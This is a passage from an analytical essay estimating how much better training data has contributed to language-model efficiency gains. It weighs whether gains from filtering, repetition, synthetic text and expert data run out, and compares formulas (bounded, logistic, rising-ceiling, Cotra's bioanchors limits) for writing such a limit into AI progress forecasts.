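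If data supplied the entire remainder, its share of the 22,000-fold gain would be 12% on the original figures and 19% on the revised ones. The study cannot show that data contributed at most the original factor of 3, as some readers concluded, because all its models trained on the same web collection, C4. For evidence on data, Gundlach and colleagues used a comparison of text collections at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Most of the common web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although DCLM-Baseline's developers claimed a tenfold gain.

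The remainder also depends on a long extrapolation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to about 10²³. In the revised paper's test of how much this matters, changing the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25%, while keeping the predictions at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, either lowers the explained gain from 3,360-fold to 485-fold or raises it to 35,860-fold. With the lower figure, the remainder is a factor of 45, or 38% of the total. With the higher figure, the algorithms explain more than the whole 22,000-fold gain, leaving nothing for data.

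The study may also undercount gains from algorithms. It credits mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, with at most a 2-fold gain. Forethought cites later papers that estimate a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the revised total to nearly 12,000 and cut the remainder to below 2. Gundlach and colleagues reply that improved ways of scaling these models fall outside the period they studied, which ends in 2023.

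### How the two studies fit together

Patel and Han's design excludes both of the large gains that Gundlach and colleagues found. The oldest recipe Patel and Han tested, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, so their comparison starts after the change from LSTMs. They also looked for the best balance of parameters and text for every recipe, so even the 2019 recipe benefits from the Chinchilla correction.

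Leaving out those two changes, the studies roughly agree on the gains from model recipes. Gundlach and colleagues found a combined gain of 1.33 times from four newer Transformer components and allowed up to 2 times more for mixture-of-experts models, for a total of up to about 2.7 times. Patel and Han's figure is 3.7 times. The figures cover different components, so they shouldn't be expected to match exactly, but both suggest that refinements to the Transformer have brought modest efficiency gains in small models.

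In the original figures from Gundlach and colleagues, scale-dependent changes account for a factor of 2,700 in the 22,000-fold gain, leaving a factor of about 8. Measured in orders of magnitude, the unexplained factor of 3.18 is 55% of that remainder but only 12% of the whole gain. Data's possible share therefore depends heavily on whether the total includes the benefits of running the Transformer at larger scales. The 3.18 is too uncertain, and combines too many causes, for the 55% to count as a measurement of data's contribution.

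The two studies also measure performance differently. Gundlach and colleagues used loss on C4 to account for an improvement in perplexity, while Patel and Han used benchmark scores. Many data gains that raise benchmark scores don't show up in perplexity on a fixed text, so better data can account for a small share of progress in perplexity but a large share of progress on benchmarks.

Patel and Han list further reasons why their joint rate of 1.57 times a year is lower than the usual estimate of about 3. Some recipe improvements may help only at larger scales or with longer inputs. Others make a finished model more efficient to run without reducing its training compute. Patel and Han also chose only one recipe and one collection for each year, so they could have missed better ones. These omissions involve both algorithms and data, so the missing gains need not split between the two in the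 same proportions as the measured gains.

### Do the data gains hold at larger scales?

A twelvefold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP may not carry over to training runs a million times larger. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested one reason the gain might shrink. They drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The strictest kept 2.1% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times.

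The unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was low, but for models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat all five filtered versions. Large models could apparently learn from the useful text that the filters had discarded without being harmed much by the rubbish. They even learned something from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on an entire unfiltered collection of 240 trillion tokens could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is at least a thousand times the compute of today's largest runs, so filtering probably still helps leading developers, though its advantage could be smaller for them than at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The experiment mainly measured loss, and it tested how much a model can learn from a fixed stock of text when compute is almost unlimited. That differs from the problem of a developer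 who has more web text than compute to train on it and must choose which text to use.

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* supports strict filtering. It finds that, with suitable changes to training, up to ten passes over a heavily filtered dataset can give better results than one pass over a dataset ten times larger. This held across several orders of magnitude of compute. Mohri and colleagues respond that such results come from training with less compute than in the conditions they studied. The tenfold gain claimed for DCLM-Baseline at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP also suggests that good selection remains valuable well above Patel and Han's scale.

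Better data can change the slope of the scaling curve as well as its height. For *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of web text, made by filtering, removing duplicates and rewriting with a language model. The versions produced different slopes, and some that ranked well at small scales fell behind at larger ones. Mixtures of natural and rewritten text did better than either alone, but the best proportion changed with model size and compute budget. These results, too, concern loss rather than benchmarks. They imply that the gain from better data, like the gain from the Transformer, can depend on scale, and that the type of improvement determines whether it grows or shrinks as scale increases. The twelvefold figure could be too high or too low for leading models, although the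 evidence on filtering alone suggests it is too high.

### Millidge's case for data

Outside these experiments, the best-known case for the importance of data comes from Millidge, who argues from experience in the field that few algorithmic changes between 2022 and 2024 had a large effect, while developers moved from barely filtered web pages to material aimed at the tasks they cared about. Millidge expects that a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data would do substantially worse on every benchmark, even if there were enough of that data for a model that large. Developers have little reason to train such a model, so the contribution of data is easy to overlook.

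Millidge also points to spending. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from AI laboratories. This shows that developers expect better data to be very valuable, but not how much efficiency they gained from it. Millidge acknowledges that developers spend far more on compute.

Ho finds the argument plausible but doubts that it explains everything. If software became 10 times more efficient each year, it would have become about a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, yet the two have broadly similar architectures. Distillation and synthetic data could explain part of that gain, but some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude models that used them. According to Epoch AI, capabilities kept improving over a recent year in which training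 compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to divide progress between data and algorithms. Tasks with automatic graders are data, but they were of little use to language models until researchers found algorithms that could learn from them, and those algorithms need suitable tasks. Millidge calls the arrival of effective reinforcement learning a breakthrough in both data and algorithms, and also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more than they did from 2022 to 2024.

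### Byrnes's estimate from nanochat

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers a rough numerical estimate based on nanochat, a low-cost language model project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. In 2026, nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down like this:

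| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Code better fitted to the hardware | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

GPT-2 trained on web pages linked from Reddit, while nanochat used FineWeb-Edu, a curated set of educational web pages. Byrnes would be shocked if this difference in data had no major effect on scores on tests of knowledge, but did not run an experiment to measure it. Byrnes also reports having no experience training language models and says the breakdown was not checked in detail.

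Measured in orders of magnitude, the eightfold gain from data is 33% of the total saving. But effective compute counts arithmetic operations, so the comparison should exclude cheaper hardware and better use of the chips. Without them, algorithms and data together give a 40-fold gain, and data's share rises to 56%, which is within the range implied by Patel and Han. This agreement adds only limited support, because Byrnes's figures are guesses chosen to multiply to about 600.

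Commenters mostly objected that Byrnes had undervalued algorithms. One listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimizer said to double efficiency on its own. An author of the Gundlach study replied that these techniques came after the period it covered. Byrnes then raised the estimate for algorithmic gains beyond the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction from 3–5 times to 10 times. The commenter who had listed the techniques also showed that large training runs had used a fairly steady 30% to 55% of their chips' peak speed since 2019, and Byrnes rewrote the account of hardware-specific improvements.

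Another exchange shows how hard it is to separate the effects of algorithms and data by comparing finished models. The commenter noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense benchmark with about a tenth of the compute, and took this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Either difference could explain the result, since the models differed in both algorithms and data.

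### A range for data's share

The experiments and estimates imply very different shares, partly because they divide different totals:

| Evidence | Total being divided | Data's share in OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Benchmark gains in small models, 2019–2025 | 52–92% |
| Patel and Han, with a tenfold Chinchilla gain added | Rough adjustment to the scale of leading models | 28–50% |
| Byrnes, without hardware and hardware-specific code | Benchmark gains from GPT-2 to nanochat | 56% |
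| Gundlach and colleagues, if data explains the whole remainder | Perplexity gains, including the change from LSTMs | 12–19% |

The second row adds the Chinchilla correction, the most important omission from the small-scale experiment. At the scale of leading models, this correction would raise the joint gain from 15 to about 150, with all of the increase credited to algorithms. Data would then supply 28% if credited last and 50% if credited first. The adjustment may overstate data's share because it assumes that text selection is worth as much to large models as to small ones. It also leaves out expert demonstrations, synthetic text and reinforcement learning tasks, which understates data's share.

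A defensible estimate is that better data produced 30% to 75% of software progress on benchmarks since about 2019, with 50% as a working value. The lower end credits algorithms with all of the Chinchilla correction and most of the overlap with data. The upper end is close to the 72% from Patel and Han's experiment, which is the average of data's share when data is credited first and when algorithms are credited first. A share near 90% would require crediting data with all of the overlap and ignoring the algorithms that matter mainly at large scale. For progress on perplexity since 2012, 10% to 20% is more reasonable, but that estimate relies on a long extrapolation, so the share could be much larger or smaller.

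If better data accounts for 30% to 75% of the benchmark-based rate of 0.78 OOM a year, it adds about 0.23 to 0.59 OOM a year. The working value for that share gives 0.39 OOM a year. Patel and Han measured only 0.10 to 0.18 OOM a year, depending on the order in which they credited the gains. More than half of the 0.39 must therefore come from gains that their experiment did not measure, such as those from expert-written material, synthetic text and reinforcement learning environments.

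## Do gains from better data run out?

People who expect gains from better data to run out may mean one of three things. Under a hard limit, only a fixed total gain remains, and the data multiplier stops growing once developers have achieved it. Under a one-time slowdown, growth slows once and then continues at the lower rate. Under diminishing returns, developers can always gain more, but each gain takes more money, compute or expert time than the last, so growth depends on how fast they increase these inputs.

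These claims lead to different forecasts. At the working value of 0.39 OOM a year, better data would add 3.9 OOM over ten years. If every step took 50% longer, the rate would fall to 0.26 OOM a year and the ten-year total to 2.6 OOM. With a hard limit of, say, 1 OOM, better data could add no more than that, however much developers spent. The best evidence for a hard limit is about filtering and repeating web text, while the case for continued gains rests on synthetic data, paid experts and reinforcement learning.

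### Filtering selects from a finite stock

A filter improves a text collection by discarding the worst of it, so its gain cannot exceed that of the best possible selection. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate that the internet holds 200 to 500 trillion tokens of text. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered collection, keeps about 3.8 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion, or less than 2%. Those tokens are already too few to train a trillion-parameter model at the ratio of tokens to parameters that the Chinchilla study recommends, even with some repetition.

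Filters can still improve. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, ranked web documents by their similarity to example questions from ten benchmarks and kept the top 10%. They trained more than 500 models to compare this method with others, and found it 4.7 times as efficient as using the unfiltered pool and about twice as efficient as DCLM-Baseline's filter. The doubling over DCLM-Baseline is 0.30 OOM, or about nine months of data progress at the working rate.

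Much of this gain came from specialisation. Compared with no filtering, efficiency rose 10.4-fold on a test of school science but only 1.8-fold on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. On 39 other benchmarks, models trained on the selected text scored 44.2, below the 46.3 of models trained on DCLM-Baseline. Mizrahi and colleagues also selected text to suit those 39 benchmarks. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on that text scored 65.0 on the original ten benchmarks, against 64.8 with DCLM-Baseline. One would expect such a small general improvement if filters were nearing the best selection the web allows, but a comparison of two filters cannot establish that.

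### Repeated text loses value

Strict filtering leaves less text than a large training run needs. Keeping the top 10% of one collection leaves 630 billion tokens, while commercial models often train on more than 15 trillion. A developer who used only the filtered text would have to train on it about 24 times to reach 15 trillion.

Muennighoff and colleagues gave the standard account of repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They treated repeated text as equivalent to a smaller amount of fresh text:

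effective tokens = U × (1 + K × (1 − exp(−n / K)))

U is the number of unique tokens, n is the number of passes after the first, and K is a constant fitted to experiments. If K is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text, and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times. More repetition never does harm in this formula, but no number of passes is worth more than 16 times the unique text.

Later experiments found that it can. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes and found that the 2023 formula predicts too low a loss when repetition is heavy. They replaced the discount on repeated tokens with a penalty for overfitting, which occurs when a model fits its training text so closely that it predicts other text less well. In its simplest version, they add this term to the predicted loss:

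penalty = P × n × N / U

N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with each extra pass and with the number of parameters per unique token. To test the formulas, the researchers trained the model that each one predicted would be best for 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 2023 formula predicted that 950 million parameters and seven passes would be best, and that model reached a perplexity of 19.3. A more detailed version of the new formula predicted 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model reached 17.7.

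*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repetition by comparing runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. Tokens in a second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh ones. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, that took about ten passes. In about a quarter of the cases Chai and Xiong could check, repetition left the model worse than a single pass over the same text.

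Their results also imply that a fixed stock of text limits the useful size of a model. For 500 million unique tokens, their fitted formula gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Spending more compute on parameters or passes beyond that point raises the loss. The models used for the fit had at most 361 million parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial models.

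Better training methods can raise the limit. Lovelace and colleagues cut the overfitting penalty by about 70% with stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's parameters small. Stronger weight decay was also necessary for the earlier finding that ten passes over strictly filtered text can beat one pass over a set ten times larger. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, a model with 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.489 after ten passes with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much. It scored 0.550 when there was enough equally well-filtered text for a single pass, so repetition still lowered the score.

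In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) also combined several separately trained models. They estimate that with unlimited compute, this approach would need 5.17 times less data than their baseline. Such gains count towards algorithms, A, not the data multiplier, D. A shortage of text can therefore limit D while software as a whole keeps improving, as long as researchers keep finding ways to learn more from the same text.

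### The best filter depends on the compute budget

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed that a data filter can help in a short training run and hurt in a longer one. They studied models that match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs and a popular filter that kept about 10% of them. When training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond 450 million examples, the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, the models using the filter had seen each pair more than 30 times, and a new pair of lower quality was more useful than another repeat.

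Mizrahi and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models even without repetition. Keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, while their scaling curves favoured keeping 30% at 10²³. They summarised the trend with a formula in which C is training compute:

percentage kept = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

Taken literally, this formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of the 5 × 10²⁶ that Mohri and colleagues give for the largest pretraining runs. But the scaling curves come from models trained with less than 10²² FLOP, and Mizrahi and colleagues warn that another formula may fit better near 100%. The shift towards lighter filtering was also much slower when they kept model size fixed and trained for longer, as developers often do to make models cheaper to run.

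The starting pool of text also matters. Mizrahi and colleagues started with text that others had already cleaned, so keeping all of it is different from training on raw web pages. That may be partly why Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text does better only at much higher compute, near 10³⁰ FLOP. In their experiments with a one-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook a moderately filtered version after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes with 2 billion tokens, and ten with 10 billion. The compute needed for raw text to do better therefore grows faster than the pool.

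Saada and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found no clear relationship between compute and the best filter once they allowed for noise. They suspect Mizrahi and colleagues got a different result by relying on extrapolation. Larger models probably do benefit from looser filters, but nobody has established how quickly the best threshold changes with model size.

The twelvefold data gain that Patel and Han measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP could therefore shrink at commercial scale. If so, gains from filtering would decline rather than level off, because a developer could lose part of an existing gain by training a larger model. But the evidence does not yet show a general decline. Mizrahi and colleagues kept 10% of the text throughout their main comparison, and their selection remained about twice as efficient as the older filters from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP.

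### The human-quality ceiling

Davidson's human-quality ceiling extends the argument from web text to data that experts produce. Below the ceiling, developers can extract skills and knowledge that people already have. Davidson gives the example of OpenAI, which reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for AI systems to learn from. The startup Mechanize builds reinforcement learning tasks in which an AI system must reproduce existing software.

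Developers have no human demonstrations of performance above the level of the best experts. An AI system would have to work out a better demonstration itself, using a lot of time and compute, and developers could then train the next system on it. Tasks based on existing software also become less useful, because they teach a model to match that software. To train a model to surpass it, developers need tasks with more ambitious goals and a way to score the results.

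Davidson still doesn't expect progress to reach a hard limit, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving the problem. Experts already build reinforcement learning environments in which models find better solutions than people have found. A model can also produce better answers by thinking for longer, and those answers can become training data. Davidson therefore predicts a one-time slowdown. Losing the human source would make each later improvement harder by about the same amount, so each might take 50% longer, but Davidson argues that progress could still accelerate.

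The slowdown may also be small. Data in many fields is already close to the ceiling, and Davidson says that if software progress in those fields has not slowed, passing the ceiling may make little difference.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that every later step becomes harder by the same amount. It holds only if checking stays easy as tasks get harder. A computer can test a short program in seconds, but it may take years to learn whether a research plan was good. If harder tasks take more effort to check, the work needed for each improvement will keep rising, not rise just once as in Davidson's slowdown. Different skills will also reach the ceiling at different times, so overall progress might slow gradually rather than all at once.

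### Synthetic data makes the stock go further

Synthetic data is training material that a model produces. Patel and Han point out that if synthetic data adds little, pretraining will lose its main source of progress, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

One strong result comes from *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which used a fixed stock of 5 billion tokens of educational web text. For each model they wanted to train, the researchers first trained a "rewriter" of the same size on that stock. They used 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model to teach it to follow instructions, then had it rewrite the whole stock as tutorials, tables, question-and-answer lists, and mathematical explanations.

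At every model size tested, up to 3 billion parameters, training on a mixture of original and rewritten text gave a lower loss than the best result from the original text alone. Models trained only on the original text began to overfit after three passes. For the largest model, the best proportion of rewritten text rose from 13% at the smallest compute budget to 71% at the largest. These budgets include the compute used to rewrite the text, but not the compute used to train the model that rewrote it.

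Because the rewriter was trained almost entirely on the same 5 billion tokens, it could add few facts that weren't already in them. Most of the benefit must have come from presenting the same material in new ways, not from distillation.

In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues used text rewritten by an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained a model with 22 billion parameters on data that was 32% rewritten text, using about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. The new model predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, although its average was slightly worse. A rewriter's ability therefore doesn't strictly limit the models that learn from it. The gains on code and mathematics probably owed more to distillation, since the rewriter had trained on better material in both subjects.

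Rewriting works less well when there is very little original text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tested a related method on models with 400 million parameters. It reports that when developers had 15% of the text they needed, adding synthetic text worked as well as having 8.6 times as many original tokens. When they had 5%, the multiplier fell to 3.4.

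*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports further limits, based on training more than 1,000 models. When a third of the web text was replaced with rephrased text, models with large data budgets reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training only on newly written "textbooks" was worse. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the gain from rephrasing may overlap with the gain from a good filter. Roberts and colleagues likewise found that rewriting helped less when the original text came from the DCLM collection.

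Kang and colleagues found little sign that better models reliably write better training data. If they did, each generation of models could renew the supply for the next. Text from a generator with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text from one with 3 billion, but a generator with 70 billion did no better and sometimes did worse. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no benefit from generators larger than 1 billion parameters for most kinds of rephrasing. It also concludes that original web text remains essential for commonsense reasoning and variety of language.

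Rephrasing may be too easy a task to benefit from a stronger model. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) reports that moving from an 8-billion-parameter generator to a 70-billion-parameter one did improve synthetic documents, though not the output of every method tested. A stronger model should help most when the training material consists of solutions a weaker model could not have found.

### Paid experts and automatic graders

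AI companies can buy new data, but skilled labour limits how quickly they can get it. Their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds reinforcement learning environments for several AI companies, says that human expertise is the main constraint. His company needs leading specialists to build tasks about attacks on AI systems, for example, and there are few to hire. McIntyre warns that rushing the work produces "slop". The supply of expert data can therefore keep growing for some time, but at rising cost, and demonstrations eventually become as good as the best available experts can make them.

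Automatic graders remove that last limit for some tasks. An AI system can generate many mathematics problems and solutions, keep the solutions that pass a check, and add them to the next model's training data. As the model improves, it finds better solutions, which provide better training data without new human examples. A reliable grader can improve a model greatly. The game-playing system AlphaZero, for example, mastered chess in four hours by playing and scoring its own games.

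Much valuable work lacks the fixed rules and clear winner that chess has. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, argues in the Transformer article that AI research depends on skills such as judging which experiments are worth running. Much of the relevant knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run yet. For such skills, an automatic grader may be as hard to build as the training data.

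### Which gains are bounded and which can be renewed

The sources of better data differ too much for one answer to cover them all:

| Source of gain | Outlook | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering web text | Hard limit, and the gain may shrink in larger models | Direct experiments, with disagreement about how fast the best filter changes |
| Repeating good text | Hard limit after several passes, which better training methods can raise | Direct experiments on small models |
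| Rewriting existing text | Probably a higher limit, since it still depends on original text | Direct experiments, mostly on one round of rewriting |
| Expert demonstrations | Rising costs, then a ceiling near the best human work | Interviews and Davidson's argument |
| Tasks with automatic graders | Renewable where checking is cheap | AlphaZero, current practice and Davidson's argument |

The evidence is strongest for the sources of gains that run out. Researchers have measured the effects of filtering, repetition and rewriting in thousands of training runs, but these studies don't measure how much compute efficiency developers gain each year from new experts or environments. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that gains from selecting web text will run out, but much less confident that other sources will replace them.

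The gains that Patel and Han measured, mostly from better selection of web text, make up less than half of the working value of 0.39 OOM a year. If those gains stopped and all the other sources kept their present pace, better data would still add 0.21 to 0.29 OOM a year. A hard limit on filtering alone would therefore slow the growth of the data multiplier. Growth would stop altogether only if gains from expert work and automatically graded tasks also ran out, and the evidence for that is weak.

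## How is a limit on data gains written into a forecast?

A forecaster needs a formula for the data multiplier D(t), and it is easiest to work with its logarithm, measured from today:

x(t) = log₁₀ D(t), with x(0) = 0

An x of 1 means a tenfold gain in efficiency, and the forecaster adds x to the growth in training compute and in other software. All the formulas below start from the same current growth rate, d. In the examples, d has a working value of 0.39 OOM a year.

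### Steady and bounded growth

The steady term needs only the growth rate:

x = d × t

The bounded term adds a ceiling, L, which is the total data gain still available:

x = L × (1 − exp(−d × t / L))

If L is 2 orders of magnitude (OOM), better data can make training at most 100 times as efficient as it is today. Growth starts at d and slows in proportion to the gain already used, so when developers have reached half of L, growth is half of d. At today's pace, the remaining gain would last L/d years, which is about five years when L is 2 OOM. Under the bounded formula, developers have achieved 63% of the gain by then, and growth has fallen to 37% of d.

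| Years from now | Steady | Bounded, L = 1 | Bounded, L = 2 | Bounded, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 0.86 | 1.25 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 3.90 | 0.98 | 1.72 | 2.49 |
| 20 | 7.80 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 3.43 |

With a ceiling of two orders of magnitude, the steady and bounded assumptions differ by about 9% in effective compute after one year, far less than the error in any estimate of software progress. After ten years they differ by a factor of about 150.

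### A one-time slowdown

Davidson's one-time slowdown takes two straight lines:

x = d × t until year T, then x = d × T + d₂ × (t − T)

T is the date of the slowdown and d₂ is the lower growth rate. If each improvement takes 50% longer after the slowdown, d₂ is 0.26 OOM a year.

| Years from now | Slowdown after 3 years | Slowdown after 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.69 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 2.99 | 3.64 |
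| 20 | 5.59 | 6.24 |

The date of the slowdown affects the total less than the rate of gains after it. Moving the slowdown from year 3 to year 8 adds 0.65 OOM to the 20-year total, while halving d₂ to 0.13 removes 2.2 OOM from the total in the middle column. The formula has no ceiling, so a forecaster who believes Davidson's argument shouldn't use the bounded term to represent it.

### A ceiling that rises

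The ceiling itself can move. New experts, new kinds of task and better ways to check answers all add to the data gain that developers could achieve. Suppose these sources raise the ceiling by s OOM a year, the renewal rate. The ceiling at time t is then L + s × t, and developers close a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each year:

dx/dt = k × (L + s × t − x), where k = d / L

Setting k to d / L makes growth start at d, as in the other formulas. The solution is:

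x = s × t + (L − s/k) × (1 − exp(−k × t))

The growth rate starts at d and settles at s. If s is 0, the first term disappears and s/k is 0, which leaves the bounded formula. If s equals d, then s/k equals L and the second term disappears, which leaves the steady formula, x = d × t.

Values of s in between give a weighted average of the two. The formula can be rearranged as:

x = (s/d) × steady + (1 − s/d) × bounded

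If the renewal rate is half of d, the forecast is therefore exactly halfway between the steady and bounded curves at every date, measured in OOM. The table uses a starting ceiling of 2 OOM.

| Years from now | s = 0 (bounded) | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.39 (steady) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 1.79 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 2.28 | 2.84 | 3.40 | 3.90 |
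| 20 | 1.96 | 3.46 | 4.95 | 6.45 | 7.80 |

People who disagree about whether data gains run out can therefore use the same formula and argue about the value of s. Over long periods, s also matters more than L. Raising s from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 3.0 OOM after 20 years, whereas raising L from 1 to 4, with s at 0.2, adds 1.2 OOM. Over five years the same changes add 0.36 and 0.33 OOM, so a short-range forecast needs reasonable values for both.

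We can also read s as the combined growth rate of the sources of data gains that do not run out. If one source is bounded and all the others grow steadily, their sum follows the same formula. The earlier estimate that data would still add 0.21 to 0.29 OOM a year without gains from selecting web text is one such value of s. It assumes that expert work, synthetic data and graded tasks all keep their present pace, so it is closer to an optimistic value than a central one.

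On this reading, L is larger than the bounded source's ceiling. Suppose filtering adds 0.14 OOM a year and has 0.5 OOM left, while other sources add 0.25 OOM a year indefinitely. L is then 1.4, because filtering supplies only about a third of present growth. A forecaster who entered 0.5 would predict the slowdown too early.

The renewal rate could fall as skilled labour gets scarcer. It could also rise above d if AI systems become good at creating tasks and checking answers, and data gains would then accelerate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate coding and then AI research, can include such an acceleration without a data term. It implicitly treats data progress as proportional to algorithmic progress, so one speeds up whenever the other does. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, guesses that modelling data would lengthen the timelines a bit,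 and moved the model's median date from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly for this reason and partly to allow for unknown flaws in the model. Adjusting a forecast by judgement is reasonable, but it doesn't show what ceiling or renewal rate the forecaster has in mind.

### Other curves with the same ceiling

Many forecasters represent a limit with an S-shaped logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest halfway up, and slowly again near the top. The bounded formula has no early slow phase, so it suits a forecast that starts from today's growth rate.

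A forecaster who uses a logistic curve must also decide how far along it the field already is. If today is the midpoint, growth is at its fastest now and further gains follow x = L × tanh(d × t / L), where tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. If the midpoint is still ahead, data gains will speed up before they slow down. Past growth is little help in choosing between these, because the lower half of a logistic curve looks much the same whatever its upper limit.

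It also matters whether the limit applies to x or to D itself. Epoch AI's direct approach model, from 2023, uses the same mathematical function as the bounded formula but applies it to the multiplier:

A = M × (1 − exp(−v / M))

Here v is what the multiplier would be without a limit, and M is the highest value the multiplier can reach. Since v grows exponentially, it stays far below M until shortly before the limit, so the multiplier's growth hardly slows until then and stops abruptly. The next table applies this method to data, alongside the other two curves. All three start at 0.39 OOM a year and have a ceiling of 2 OOM.

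| Years from now | Bounded | Logistic, midpoint today | Limit on the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.92 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 1.96 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

After five years, the first and last columns differ by a factor of more than three, although they are based on the same present rate and final limit. The choice should depend on how the gains run out. The bounded formula fits if developers use the best material first, so that each further gain is smaller, while a limit on the multiplier fits a source that stays equally productive until it is used up. Filtering seems closer to the first case, but nobody has measured how gains from better data as a whole run out.

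In Epoch AI's model, the limit covers all algorithmic progress. The researchers based it on an internal poll, and their settings imply a median limit of 5.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) above the 2022 level, with an 80% interval of about 2 to 12 OOM. At the median growth rate of 0.37 OOM a year, efficiency would rise by about 2.6 OOM by 2029, halfway to the limit. The limit would reduce that year's efficiency multiplier by only about 0.1%. If the researchers had applied the same limit to the logarithm of the multiplier, it would have reduced the multiplier by a factor of 3.4. A forecast can therefore include a limit that barely affects its central result.

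### Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress

An influential early forecast, Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), put a limit on algorithmic progress as a whole. The report estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra first used six comparisons with biology, or anchors, to estimate how much compute this would take with 2020 methods. She then assumed the amount would fall over time as algorithms improved.

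As Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, Cotra used logistic curves for algorithmic progress, compute prices and spending, so each improved at a roughly constant exponential rate and then levelled off. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* adds that the limit on algorithmic progress depended on the anchor. Cotra chose these values:

| Anchor | Compute needed halves every | Maximum improvement from 2020 |
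|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 | 3.5 years | 2 OOM |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 3 years | 2 OOM |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 years | 3 OOM |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 2 years | 3 OOM |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 2 years | 4 OOM |
| Evolution: computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 2 years | 5 OOM |

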